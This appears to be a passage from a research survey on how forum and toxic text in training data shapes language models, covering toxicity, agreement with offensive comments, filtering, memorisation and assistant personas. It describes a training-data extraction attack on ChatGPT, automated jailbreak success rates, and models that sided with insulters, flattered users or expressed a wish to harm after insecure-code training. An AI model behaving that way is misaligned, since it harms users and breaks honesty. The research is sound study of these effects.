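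Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 OpenWebText documents, either toxic or non-toxic. They gave each version the first halves of sentences and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each one. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
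| Further trained on non-toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further trained on toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |

This is good evidence that toxic training text makes a model use more hostile words, because the two retrained versions differed only in their documents. Using Perspective for both selection and scoring probably exaggerates the difference, as it may have for Longpre and colleagues. The experiment also can't show whether the model would be rude to a person, because the model only completed sentences and didn't reply to anyone.

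Models may also pick up toxic language from sources other than hostile web text. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, produced toxic text after 60% of non-toxic openings, compared with 48% for GPT-2.

### Siding with an attacker

DialoGPT's developers warned that it might agree with offensive statements. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often it did. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive, and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each write the next reply. For each thread, five paid workers marked which messages were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the earlier ones.

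Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. In five million other threads, labeled by automatic classifiers, users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people rarely reply to an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, the archive overstates how many readers agree with such comments, and no insult filter would fix that. For example, a hundred people may read an attack on another user and dislike it, but if only two reply and both agree with the attack, a model trained on the thread learns only from the agreement.

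The results also show why hostile words and agreement with hostile comments need separate tests. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of those by Reddit users. Its developers' filter for offensive phrases seems to have reduced its profanity, but the model still insulted people and agreed with those who did.

The researchers next tried to change DialoGPT's behaviour by fine-tuning it on selected Reddit replies. They then had it reply to 500 threads that ended with an offensive comment and used classifiers to judge the replies. The figures for Reddit users come from a different set of 500 threads.

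| Who replied | Offensive replies | Replies that agreed with the offensive comment |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 29.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-3 | 41.0% | 18.6% |
| BlenderBot | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe replies | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe replies that took no side | 18.2% | 9.0% |

Fine-tuning on safe replies nearly halved the number of offensive replies but made agreement more common. Agreement fell only when the researchers also selected replies that took no side. BlenderBot, which Facebook had fine-tuned on polite conversations, also produced few insults and agreed a lot, often beginning its replies with phrases such as "I know right?"

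The stance classifier behind the last column was weak and tended to miss agreement, so the researchers also had people judge replies in 250 of the threads. BlenderBot again had the fewest offensive replies (14%) and the most that agreed (26%). DialoGPT's figures were 26% and 21%. BlenderBot may have agreed more partly because it took a side more often in general, since it also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT (14% against 7%). About a third of DialoGPT's replies did not make sense in context, which made it harder for them to express agreement.

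The study's main weakness is that people often disagree about whether a reply expresses agreement. The paid workers' consistency was 0.22 for stance and 0.42 for offensiveness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers counted a reply as agreeing if two of the five workers thought it did, and these combined labels closely matched one careful annotator's labels on 40 threads.

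The study doesn't separately measure how often a model insults someone who has just been rude. Its data could be used to count this, because the workers recorded whom each offensive reply insulted, including earlier commenters. For now, the best evidence on this question is OPT-175B's tendency to give unsafe replies after unsafe messages.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a developer who plans to detoxify a model later may do better to include some toxic text in pretraining. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The amount of C4 stayed at about 20 billion tokens, while 4chan's share of the data rose from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. They trained each version twice.

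The amount of C4 stayed constant, so the 4chan posts did not displace any clean text. General ability barely changed, with MMLU scores between 31.2% and 32.8% at equal numbers of training tokens. The model trained on 20% 4chan data scored highest, though the differences are small enough to be noise.

The argument depends on how models represent ideas. A model has to keep track of more features of text than it has dimensions to store them in, so some features share directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

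E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another feature. If the toxic direction overlaps with, say, the one for medical language, pushing a model away from toxicity will also damage what it writes about medicine.

The researchers first tested this on a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 features. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a model, because some feature must have an entanglement of at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. When a group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them sharply reduced their entanglement. Toxic text is rare in C4, so the researchers expected that adding 4chan posts would likewise reduce the entanglement of toxicity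 in Olmo.

To check, they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe that can tell toxic text from harmless text shows that the model represents the difference. Adding 25% 4chan raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it also produced more components with especially accurate probes. Those components matter most for the next step, called inference-time intervention or steering:

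1. Give the model texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and record the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text.
2. Train a probe on each head's outputs. The probe finds the direction that best separates toxic from harmless text.
3. Choose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. Each time the model writes a token, push the outputs of those heads away from the toxic direction.

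In simplified form, step 4 replaces a head's output a with a − αv, where v is the toxic direction and α is the steering strength. The researchers used strengths of 4, 8 and 12. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so whoever runs the model can adjust the strength or turn steering off.

The test used 3,000 openings from ToxiGen, which includes hostile statements about minorities, and 3,000 from the collection by Gehman and colleagues. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means the treatment has damaged the model's general ability.

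| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RealToxicityPrompts | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
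| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. Steered models were least toxic at 10% 4chan data. At higher percentages, toxicity after steering rose but stayed below that of the C4 model.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength favors the 4chan model, because steering also damaged it more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23 (a perplexity increase from about 14 to 25). It is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a lower loss than the C4 model with medium steering and beat it on both tests. But the 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had nearly equal losses, and each did better on one test. The 4chan model's advantage is therefore convincing with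 weak steering but uncertain with stronger steering.

Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on example responses and direct preference optimisation (DPO), two standard post-training methods. DPO trains a model to prefer the better of two responses.

| Share of 4chan | ToxiGen after fine-tuning | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | Loss after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
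| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

The DPO results may be the strongest in the paper. Adding 10% 4chan text to the pretraining data more than halved toxicity after DPO on one test, with almost no change in loss, and DPO is much closer than steering to how developers train assistants. The 4chan text helped very little when models were fine-tuned only on example responses.

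The steered 4chan model also resisted deliberate attacks slightly better. An automated method for finding prompts that produce harmful answers succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests against this model and 46% against the steered C4 model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

The paper calls this result a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but that claim is too strong. The experiment used one small model and one of the most hostile forums on the web. No version of the model was trained on the same amount of civil forum text, so part of the benefit might come from informal writing of any kind. A model with a hundred times more parameters might also have enough capacity to represent toxicity cleanly without extra examples.

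The bigger limitation for conversation is that the models continued passages instead of answering people. The scores measure hostile words, so they may not detect a steered model that politely takes the attacker's side, as BlenderBot did.

### Partisan threads and popular posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether a model still picks up opinions from threads after hateful messages are removed. They collected left-leaning, right-leaning and non-partisan text from both Reddit and news sites, filtered out posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, and trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on each of the six collections.

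They then tested the models on a questionnaire of 62 political statements. RoBERTa filled the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to words like "agree" and "disagree". The answers produce a social score and an economic score, each ranging from −10 (most liberal or left-wing) to 10 (most conservative or right-wing).

Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, an unusually large change. Most of the others were small. On average, Reddit text shifted RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. On the economic scale, the averages were 0.90 and 0.61.

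Threads can therefore change which statements a model endorses even without openly hateful posts. The back-and-forth of a thread may not be the cause, because Reddit and news also differ in topics and style. Filling in a blank in a questionnaire is also very different from taking sides in an argument between two people. A test of whether models take sides could attribute the same attack to a left-wing poster and a right-wing poster, then compare which poster each model supports.

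Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, studied a different kind of bad text. Their "junk" was posts on Twitter (now X) with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. They further trained four finished assistants on 1.22 million tokens of either junk or control posts, then briefly trained each on instruction examples.

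The table shows two of the four. In the first test, the model is asked to reason step by step about school science, and in the second it has to find information in long texts. The risk score measures compliance with harmful requests, and the last row comes from a personality test.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: neither | Llama 3 8B: control posts | Llama 3 8B: junk posts | Qwen 2.5 7B: neither | Qwen 2.5 7B: control posts | Qwen 2.5 7B: junk posts |
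|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Risk (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| "Psychopathy" (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The effects look alarming in Llama but are much smaller in Qwen. The control posts also raised Llama's psychopathy score, from 2.2 to 39.7, so something about training a finished assistant on tweets seems to disrupt its behavior even when the tweets aren't junk. In a second experiment, the researchers had a language model sort tweets by quality. Training Llama on the high-quality ones raised its risk score to 83.8, compared with 68.0 for long, unpopular tweets.

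Popularity had an effect separate from post length. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, Llama's science score was 16.6 points lower with popular posts than with ignored ones. Selecting by length alone gave a gap of 10 points. Length had the larger effect on long texts and on risk. Dolma includes only Reddit comments that were both upvoted and long, so its selection rule excludes short posts but favors popular ones.

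The junk-trained Llama gave no reasoning before 84% of its wrong science answers, which is the result most relevant to conversation. Training on ten times as many instruction examples did not fully restore its science score, which remained 17.3 points below the original model's.

These results are not evidence about flame wars, because the junk posts were short and popular but not necessarily hostile, and the researchers trained on single posts without the replies. They also limit their conclusions to Twitter. The study is still a warning that text without insults can change a model's habits and pass through a toxicity filter.

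### Whether to filter hostile text

The case for filtering training text is simplest for anyone who will use a base model as it is. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold. Like Gehman and colleagues, they counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. They also tested filtering the output of a model trained on unfiltered text, sampling up to four continuations and stopping at the first that a separate classifier labelled harmless.

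| Filter | C4 documents kept | Toxic after a non-toxic opening | Toxic after a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Training text, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Training text, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Training text, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Output only | 100% | 5% | 31% |

Filtering the training text reduced toxicity on this test, and human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. But filtering the output reduced toxicity more on the same test and did not affect pretraining. This seriously weakens the case for discarding hostile text when developers control how people use the model.

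The argument changes if someone downloads the model and leaves out the output filter or the steering, because they would then have the more toxic version. Li and colleagues cite evidence that post-training tends to bypass what a model has learned about toxicity without erasing it, and that even innocent fine-tuning can undo the protection. They see this as a reason to give the model a clearer grasp of toxicity from the start, but it is equally a reason not to teach it 4chan's habits. Their experiment doesn't settle the question, because they did not fine-tune the treated models again to see which ones returned to toxic output.

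Filtering also has drawbacks. The model trained with the strictest filter in the table predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, though much of that loss may come from training on only 22% of the documents. It was also a worse basis for a toxicity classifier. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models likewise became worse at recognising toxic text, and an assistant will struggle to respond well to insults it can't recognise.

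Welbl and colleagues found that filtering worsened models' predictions of tweets in African-American English more than tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans, and of text about women more than text about men. One reason is that Perspective can misclassify the mention of a minority as an attack on it. Of the strictest model's outputs that Perspective still rated as probably toxic, 30% contained the word "gay". People judged most of the highest-scoring outputs from heavily detoxified models harmless. A different classifier might make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that hate-speech detectors built on their partisan models had similar overall accuracy but differed in how they classified attacks on particular groups.

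For a model that will go through post-training, the evidence favours keeping a modest amount of hostile text and correcting hostile behaviour later, though this evidence comes from small models and mostly concerns hostile words. For a base model that people will use directly, a mild filter makes more sense than a strict one. Neither policy addresses the habit of siding with an insult, since a toxicity filter can remove the insult but keep a reply that endorses it, such as "I know, right?"

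Filtering threads also requires deciding how much to remove. Deleting only the hostile message leaves replies to a message that is no longer in the data, while deleting the whole thread also removes replies from anyone who calmed things down. Rinaldi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that models could learn from moderators how to handle provocation. This possibility is a sensible reason to keep some hostile threads whole.

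Moderators' behaviour is difficult to use as an example for an assistant because they often delete the offending post, ban its author or close the thread, and an assistant can't do most of these things in the middle of a conversation. Flashback-GPT learned to announce that it was locking duplicate threads, copying moderators' wording without their judgement. The most useful examples may come from ordinary members, such as Cho, who tells Ben to be nice and then answers Ana's question.

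Researchers could test the suggestion by training identical models on three versions of the same heated threads. The first would omit the hostile messages, and the second would include everything. The third would include the hostile messages but give their tokens zero weight in the loss, as developers do with the user's words in post-training, so that the model would learn to predict Cho's reply without learning to produce Ben's jab. The researchers would then compare how the models reply when people insult them and when people insult someone else in front of them.

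## Forum traces in finished assistants

Flashback-GPT's notices about duplicate threads were easy to trace to the forum it trained on. An assistant's habits are much harder to trace, because post-training changes how a model talks and sometimes uses forum text too. The clearest traces of forums in language models, memorised posts and a few odd usernames, show that the data included forum text but reveal little about how an assistant converses.

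### Memorised posts

In 2020, researchers recovered forum text from GPT-2, which is a base model and so gives a starting point for thinking about assistants. Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, worked in four steps:

1. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens. Some started from nothing, and others from the first few words of a web page.
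2. They ranked the samples with six measures of how familiar the text seemed to be to the model. One compared GPT-2's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the same text. Text that GPT-2 predicted easily but the program could not shrink much was probably memorised.
3. They chose 1,800 high-ranking samples and searched the web for exact matches.
4. They sent all 1,800 to GPT-2's developers, who checked them against the original training data.

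Of the 604 memorised passages confirmed in GPT-2, 53 were forum or wiki entries, while news, the largest category, had 109. The researchers counted forums and wikis together and picked samples that looked memorised, so these numbers can't show what share of GPT-2's memorised text came from forums. The compression measure often found strings repeated on forums or wikis, as one would expect if repetition drives memorisation.

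Post-training does not erase memorised text. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent $200 on queries to the ChatGPT of the time and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. They prompted it to repeat a single word until it began producing other text. A model that can be made to reproduce a forum post this way doesn't necessarily write like a forum user in ordinary use.

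### Reddit usernames as tokens

Some assistants have mishandled Reddit usernames. The cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build it before they train the model, often from a different collection of text. It starts with very small pieces and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, so a username that appears often enough in that collection becomes a single token. If the model's training text rarely contains that username, training barely adjusts the numbers that represent the token, and the model may handle it erratically. People call these "glitch tokens".

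The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces it and several others to r/counting, a Reddit community whose members post ever-larger whole numbers. A chart of the most prolific counters seems to have put their names into the tokenizer's data. One of them, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that GPT-4 treated " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when people asked it to repeat the name.

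Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens automatically by looking for those whose internal representation had hardly changed in training, then prompting the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile but used GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200 of these tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX-20B, which was also trained on the Pile but used a tokenizer built from it, had only 10.

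A glitch token is therefore odd evidence of Reddit's influence. It shows that the tokenizer's training data included Reddit text, but the glitch happens because the username appeared too rarely in the model's own training data. Posts of numbers in sequence would also teach a model little about conversation.

### Linking an answer to training documents

Researchers would learn more if they could start with something an assistant wrote and find the training documents responsible. Retraining the model without each document would cost far too much, but an influence function can estimate the result. Let f be the log-probability of the answer and L(z) the loss on a training sequence z. If z had counted slightly more in training, f would have changed by approximately

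−∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

for each unit of extra weight. Here ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. In other words, z has a positive influence if learning to predict z better also makes the answer more probable.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over many training sequences, so searching for a single thread that made an assistant polite would probably be futile. When a model played a role, the most influential sequences mainly contained examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, which suggests imitation. This is the paper's closest finding to a dialogue habit, but it doesn't single out forums, because such behaviour also occurs in novels.

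They also found that a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If this holds for Usenet, top-posted replies might teach a model almost nothing about how to answer a question, because the answer comes before the quoted question.

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's Olmo models, finds passages that appear word for word in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. A match proves that the words were in the data, but not that the model learned them from that document or would have answered differently without it. The absence of a match proves even less, because a model can pick up a manner of speaking without copying any sentence.

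Exact matching is especially poorly suited to tracing dialogue habits, because the tool favours long, distinctive stretches of text, while phrases such as "I know, right?" are short and common. Influence functions are better suited in principle, because they estimate an effect and don't require shared wording. But a habit is a pattern across many answers, so researchers would have to add up the influence of forum pages over hundreds of replies and compare it with the influence of other text. Neither method appears to have traced a conversational trait to discussion text in any published work.

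### Forum votes and answers in post-training

Even a convincing link to a forum would not show that the habit came from pretraining, because developers also use forums in post-training. Votes are a cheap source of preference judgements. A developer takes two replies to the same message and trains a second model, called a preference model, to give the more popular one a higher score. The usual loss is

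−log σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

with s₁ the score of the preferred reply and s₂ the score of the other. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and it approaches zero as the preferred reply pulls ahead. The assistant then trains to write replies that score well.

In the baking thread, Cho's comment has nine points and Ben's has three, but they can't form a pair because Cho is answering Ben and Ben is answering Ana. Dee's reply to Ana could be paired with Ben's. If readers had voted Dee's reply higher than Ben's, the preference model would learn to favour it, whether readers liked it for its accuracy, kindness or humour.

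In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained preference models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on judgements made for the purpose. Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, consists of pairs of Reddit comments on the same post. Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so the dataset uses pairs in which the later comment had the higher score. This corrects for timing, but the scores still reflect each community's taste.

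Forums also supply example answers. *LIMA* (2023) describes a model that Meta researchers and their colleagues fine-tuned on a small, carefully chosen set of examples, many from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. They left out Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. This makes forum text look more like an assistant's by removing signs of the writer and the thread. A model trained on it can learn how a good forum answer explains something without learning how people in a thread respond to one another.

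This makes it harder to attribute an assistant's forum-like habits to pretraining. An assistant that gives long, orderly answers like those on Stack Exchange might have learned to do so from the copy of Stack Exchange in its pretraining data, from example answers, or from a preference model trained on votes. Paid raters who prefer such answers could have had the same effect, even without any forum text in post-training. Text written by earlier assistants is another possible source.

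Comparing an assistant with its base model can show whether the habit began in post-training. Even if it did, pretraining may have made the habit easier to learn. To separate the effects of the two stages properly, researchers would need four models, one for each combination of pretraining with or without threads and post-training with or without forum material.

### Imitating Reddit users

A finished assistant can write like a forum member when asked. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the imitation could fool readers. They took real Reddit discussions from December 2023, recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them, and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite every comment, keeping the opening post, the reply tree and each comment's approximate length. Readers saw the real and artificial versions side by side and tried to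 pick the one people had written.

The 203 participants whose answers counted were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the human version, they recognised it in 32% of the GPT-4o pairs and 12% of the Llama pairs.

The table shows how often a typical participant would choose correctly, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. That model assumes length has the same effect for both language models.

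| Comments shown | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

Only the result for eight comments differs significantly from the result for one. Longer threads should offer more clues, but the researchers suspect that readers lost focus by the sixteenth comment.

Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Llama did better partly because its training data probably contained more social media text. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the two models differ in many other ways and neither developer has published its training data. GPT-4o may have done worse simply because it had more post-training to make it sound professional.

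The prompt is as informative as the score because the researchers evidently expected the models to sound like assistants unless told otherwise. They told the models that they were not on Reddit to help anyone, should not explicitly agree with other users and had no need to reassure them. They also asked for typos and suggested leaving off the final full stop. The researchers refined the prompt after a pilot study.

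Readers still noticed assistant-like habits. The researchers analysed comments from participants who chose correctly at least 80% of the time. About half mentioned either tone or excessive formality (the paper's text and table differ on which). Another 19% mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement, and 14% mentioned length, even though the artificial comments were supposed to match the real ones in length.

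If an assistant agrees more than Reddit users do, even after being told not to, then imitation of Reddit is unlikely to fully explain the habit. Post-training is a more likely source of the extra agreement. The complaints about agreement reflect only a few readers' impressions, so counting how often the assistant and Reddit users agree in their comments would be a better test.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, set the harder task of imitating particular people. They collected discussions from r/science, a heavily moderated community, and chose comments by people who had written at least eight others there. Each comment had at least five others above it in its chain of replies. They gave Gemini 1.0 Pro the post, the earlier comments and samples of the person's writing, and had it write the missing comment.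 In a second version, they also gave it the replies that followed.

Classifiers, not people, compared each generated comment with the real one, so the study has no detection rate. In the basic task, the two matched 91% of the time on whether they contained a question or a statement and 74% of the time on formality, counting only features present in the real comment. Gemini was too formal and asked too few questions. It did much worse on emotion: the generated and real comments agreed on whether anger was present only 54% of the time, and on joy 65%. They agreed on love 99% of the time, but probably because comments about science contain very little of it.

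The paper concludes that Gemini expressed too little joy and too much anger, but its statistics seem to show the opposite. The researchers subtracted the model's score from the real user's, so a negative result means that the model scored higher. When Gemini could see the later replies, the test statistic was −29.79 for joy and 42.96 for anger. On that reading, Gemini expressed more joy and less anger than the people it imitated. The paper's conclusion about formality depends on reading the signs this way. The corrected result would also fit the Collective Turing Test, where readers noticed that the artificial Reddit users were too polite.

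Both studies gave the models a ready-made thread. Balog, Radlinski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content*, found that models had trouble producing a realistic thread structure when simply prompted to write a whole discussion. An assistant can evidently write a passable Reddit comment and still need help deciding who should answer whom. To fix this, they had a model write an outline first. Each line names a speaker, identifies the message being answered and summarises the reply. In one outline, somebody suggests removing a popcorn machine from an office bar, and the owner refuses because it was a gift. The model then turns each summary into a full message.

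All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting limitation is that prompting a model to write as a Reddit user shows which registers it can produce, not which one it uses by default. To find the default register, researchers have to leave that instruction out.

### The persona selection model

One account of post-training explains how a model could keep the ability to write as Ben while normally behaving more like Cho. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the general idea to earlier writers.

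In one of their examples, Marks and colleagues write that a model has to represent the participants' goals, personalities and writing styles to predict how a web forum discussion continues. Even before post-training, developers could get a rough assistant by showing a base model examples of helpful conversations, which make a helpful reply the most probable continuation. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt from Askell and colleagues with 14 such examples.

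On this account, post-training works like evidence about who is speaking. Suppose that, before post-training, a reply to a beginner's question is nine times as likely under the model to come from a sarcastic regular as from a patient one. Suppose also that the patient regular is nine times as likely as the sarcastic one to write the sort of answer developers use as an example. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the patient character by nine. The odds go from 1:9 to 1:1 after one example, 9:1 after two and 81:1 after three. The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that post-training is nothing more than this kind of updating. But the calculation shows how a fairly small set of polite dialogues could change a model's tone, as fine-tuning did for BlenderBot.

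Applied to forum habits, the account leads to several predictions:

- An assistant should keep some manners of helpful people in its pretraining data, including manners that nobody trained it to have.
- Traits that go together in people should change together. Training an assistant to give curt replies might also make it sarcastic.
- Rude characters should remain available, and the right context or further training could bring them back.
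- A finished model that sees text outside its usual chat format should often continue it as a base model would, perhaps by writing several people's posts.

There is some evidence for each, though almost none of it comes from forums. On unplanned habits, Marks and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Forum members normally write this way, but so do journalists. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter article for general readers, goes further, describing human-like behaviour as the default and saying that the company would not know how to avoid it.

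The evidence that traits change together is stronger. In one set of experiments, models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Persona selection explains the difference by what each version implies about the writer, since sabotaging code is malicious but writing a requested example is not. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants short answers should have the user ask for them in the training examples, because otherwise the model may learn to be curt with people.

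#### Do rude characters survive?

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for characters' traits inside OLMo-3, a model with seven billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. For each one, they followed these steps:

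1. Describe a character who has the trait and another who has the opposite, and have the model write about what each would do.
2. Keep only coherent passages in which the intended trait comes through.
3. Average the model's internal activity over each set of passages, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction called a persona vector.
4. Steer the model along that direction, and measure how much more of the trait appears.

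Working vectors could be extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour was still weak by the end. Vectors from the unfinished base model also changed the behaviour of the fully trained assistant, so post-training had not removed the representation of rudeness or replaced it with an unrelated one. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, though early vectors for evil had little effect on its finished version.

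Post-training on example dialogues weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, which the researchers attribute to the examples' polite tone. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only after direct preference optimisation. Each effect is the amount that steering adds to the model's usual behaviour, so a smaller effect for the sycophancy vector could mean that the model resists flattering people, or that it already flatters them so much that steering adds little.

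The study does not show which training text formed the vectors. A side experiment on the evil trait suggests that dialogue has no special role. The researchers extracted the evil vector from three kinds of writing and tested each version on all three. The table shows how much each version raised the evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Writing used to extract the vector | Effect on descriptions | Effect on dialogue | Effect on stories |
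|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a character | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The vector from stories had a larger effect on dialogue than any other, including the vector from dialogue itself. If the same is true of impoliteness, a model could learn to be rude in conversation partly from novels, and removing flame wars from its training data might not remove the rude character.

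*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar continuity between base models and assistants. Simple classifiers detected emotion in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in their tuned versions. The paper presents this as support for persona selection, but recognising an emotion is different from expressing it. A model has to recognise Ben's irritation whether it then joins in or calms him down.

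Marks and colleagues cite one experiment showing that pretraining text can shape a finished assistant's character. When researchers added more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data, the assistant behaved worse after post-training, and adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment with forum threads, which might affect an assistant less because they show how people behave rather than how AI does.

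#### When the Assistant writes other people's lines

Outside a chat, finished models often act like base models. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, and it continued them as if they were part of a data file. It might similarly continue the thread if given a forum page.

But the Assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes for other speakers. In one test, the user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model generally gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

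If the same leakage affects tone, it would explain why artificial Reddit users are too polite. A finished assistant writing Ben's part would retain what it learned about how a sarcastic regular sounds, but some of the Assistant's politeness would appear in his lines. Giving the same unfinished threads to a base model and its finished version would test this, but neither Reddit study included a base model.

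#### Criticism

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They cite studies that found features in post-trained models with no counterpart in the base model, though in one study these were less than 1% of the total. Many of these features relate to conversation, including refusals and responses to false information. The way an assistant corrects a user may therefore come more from post-training than from forum posts.

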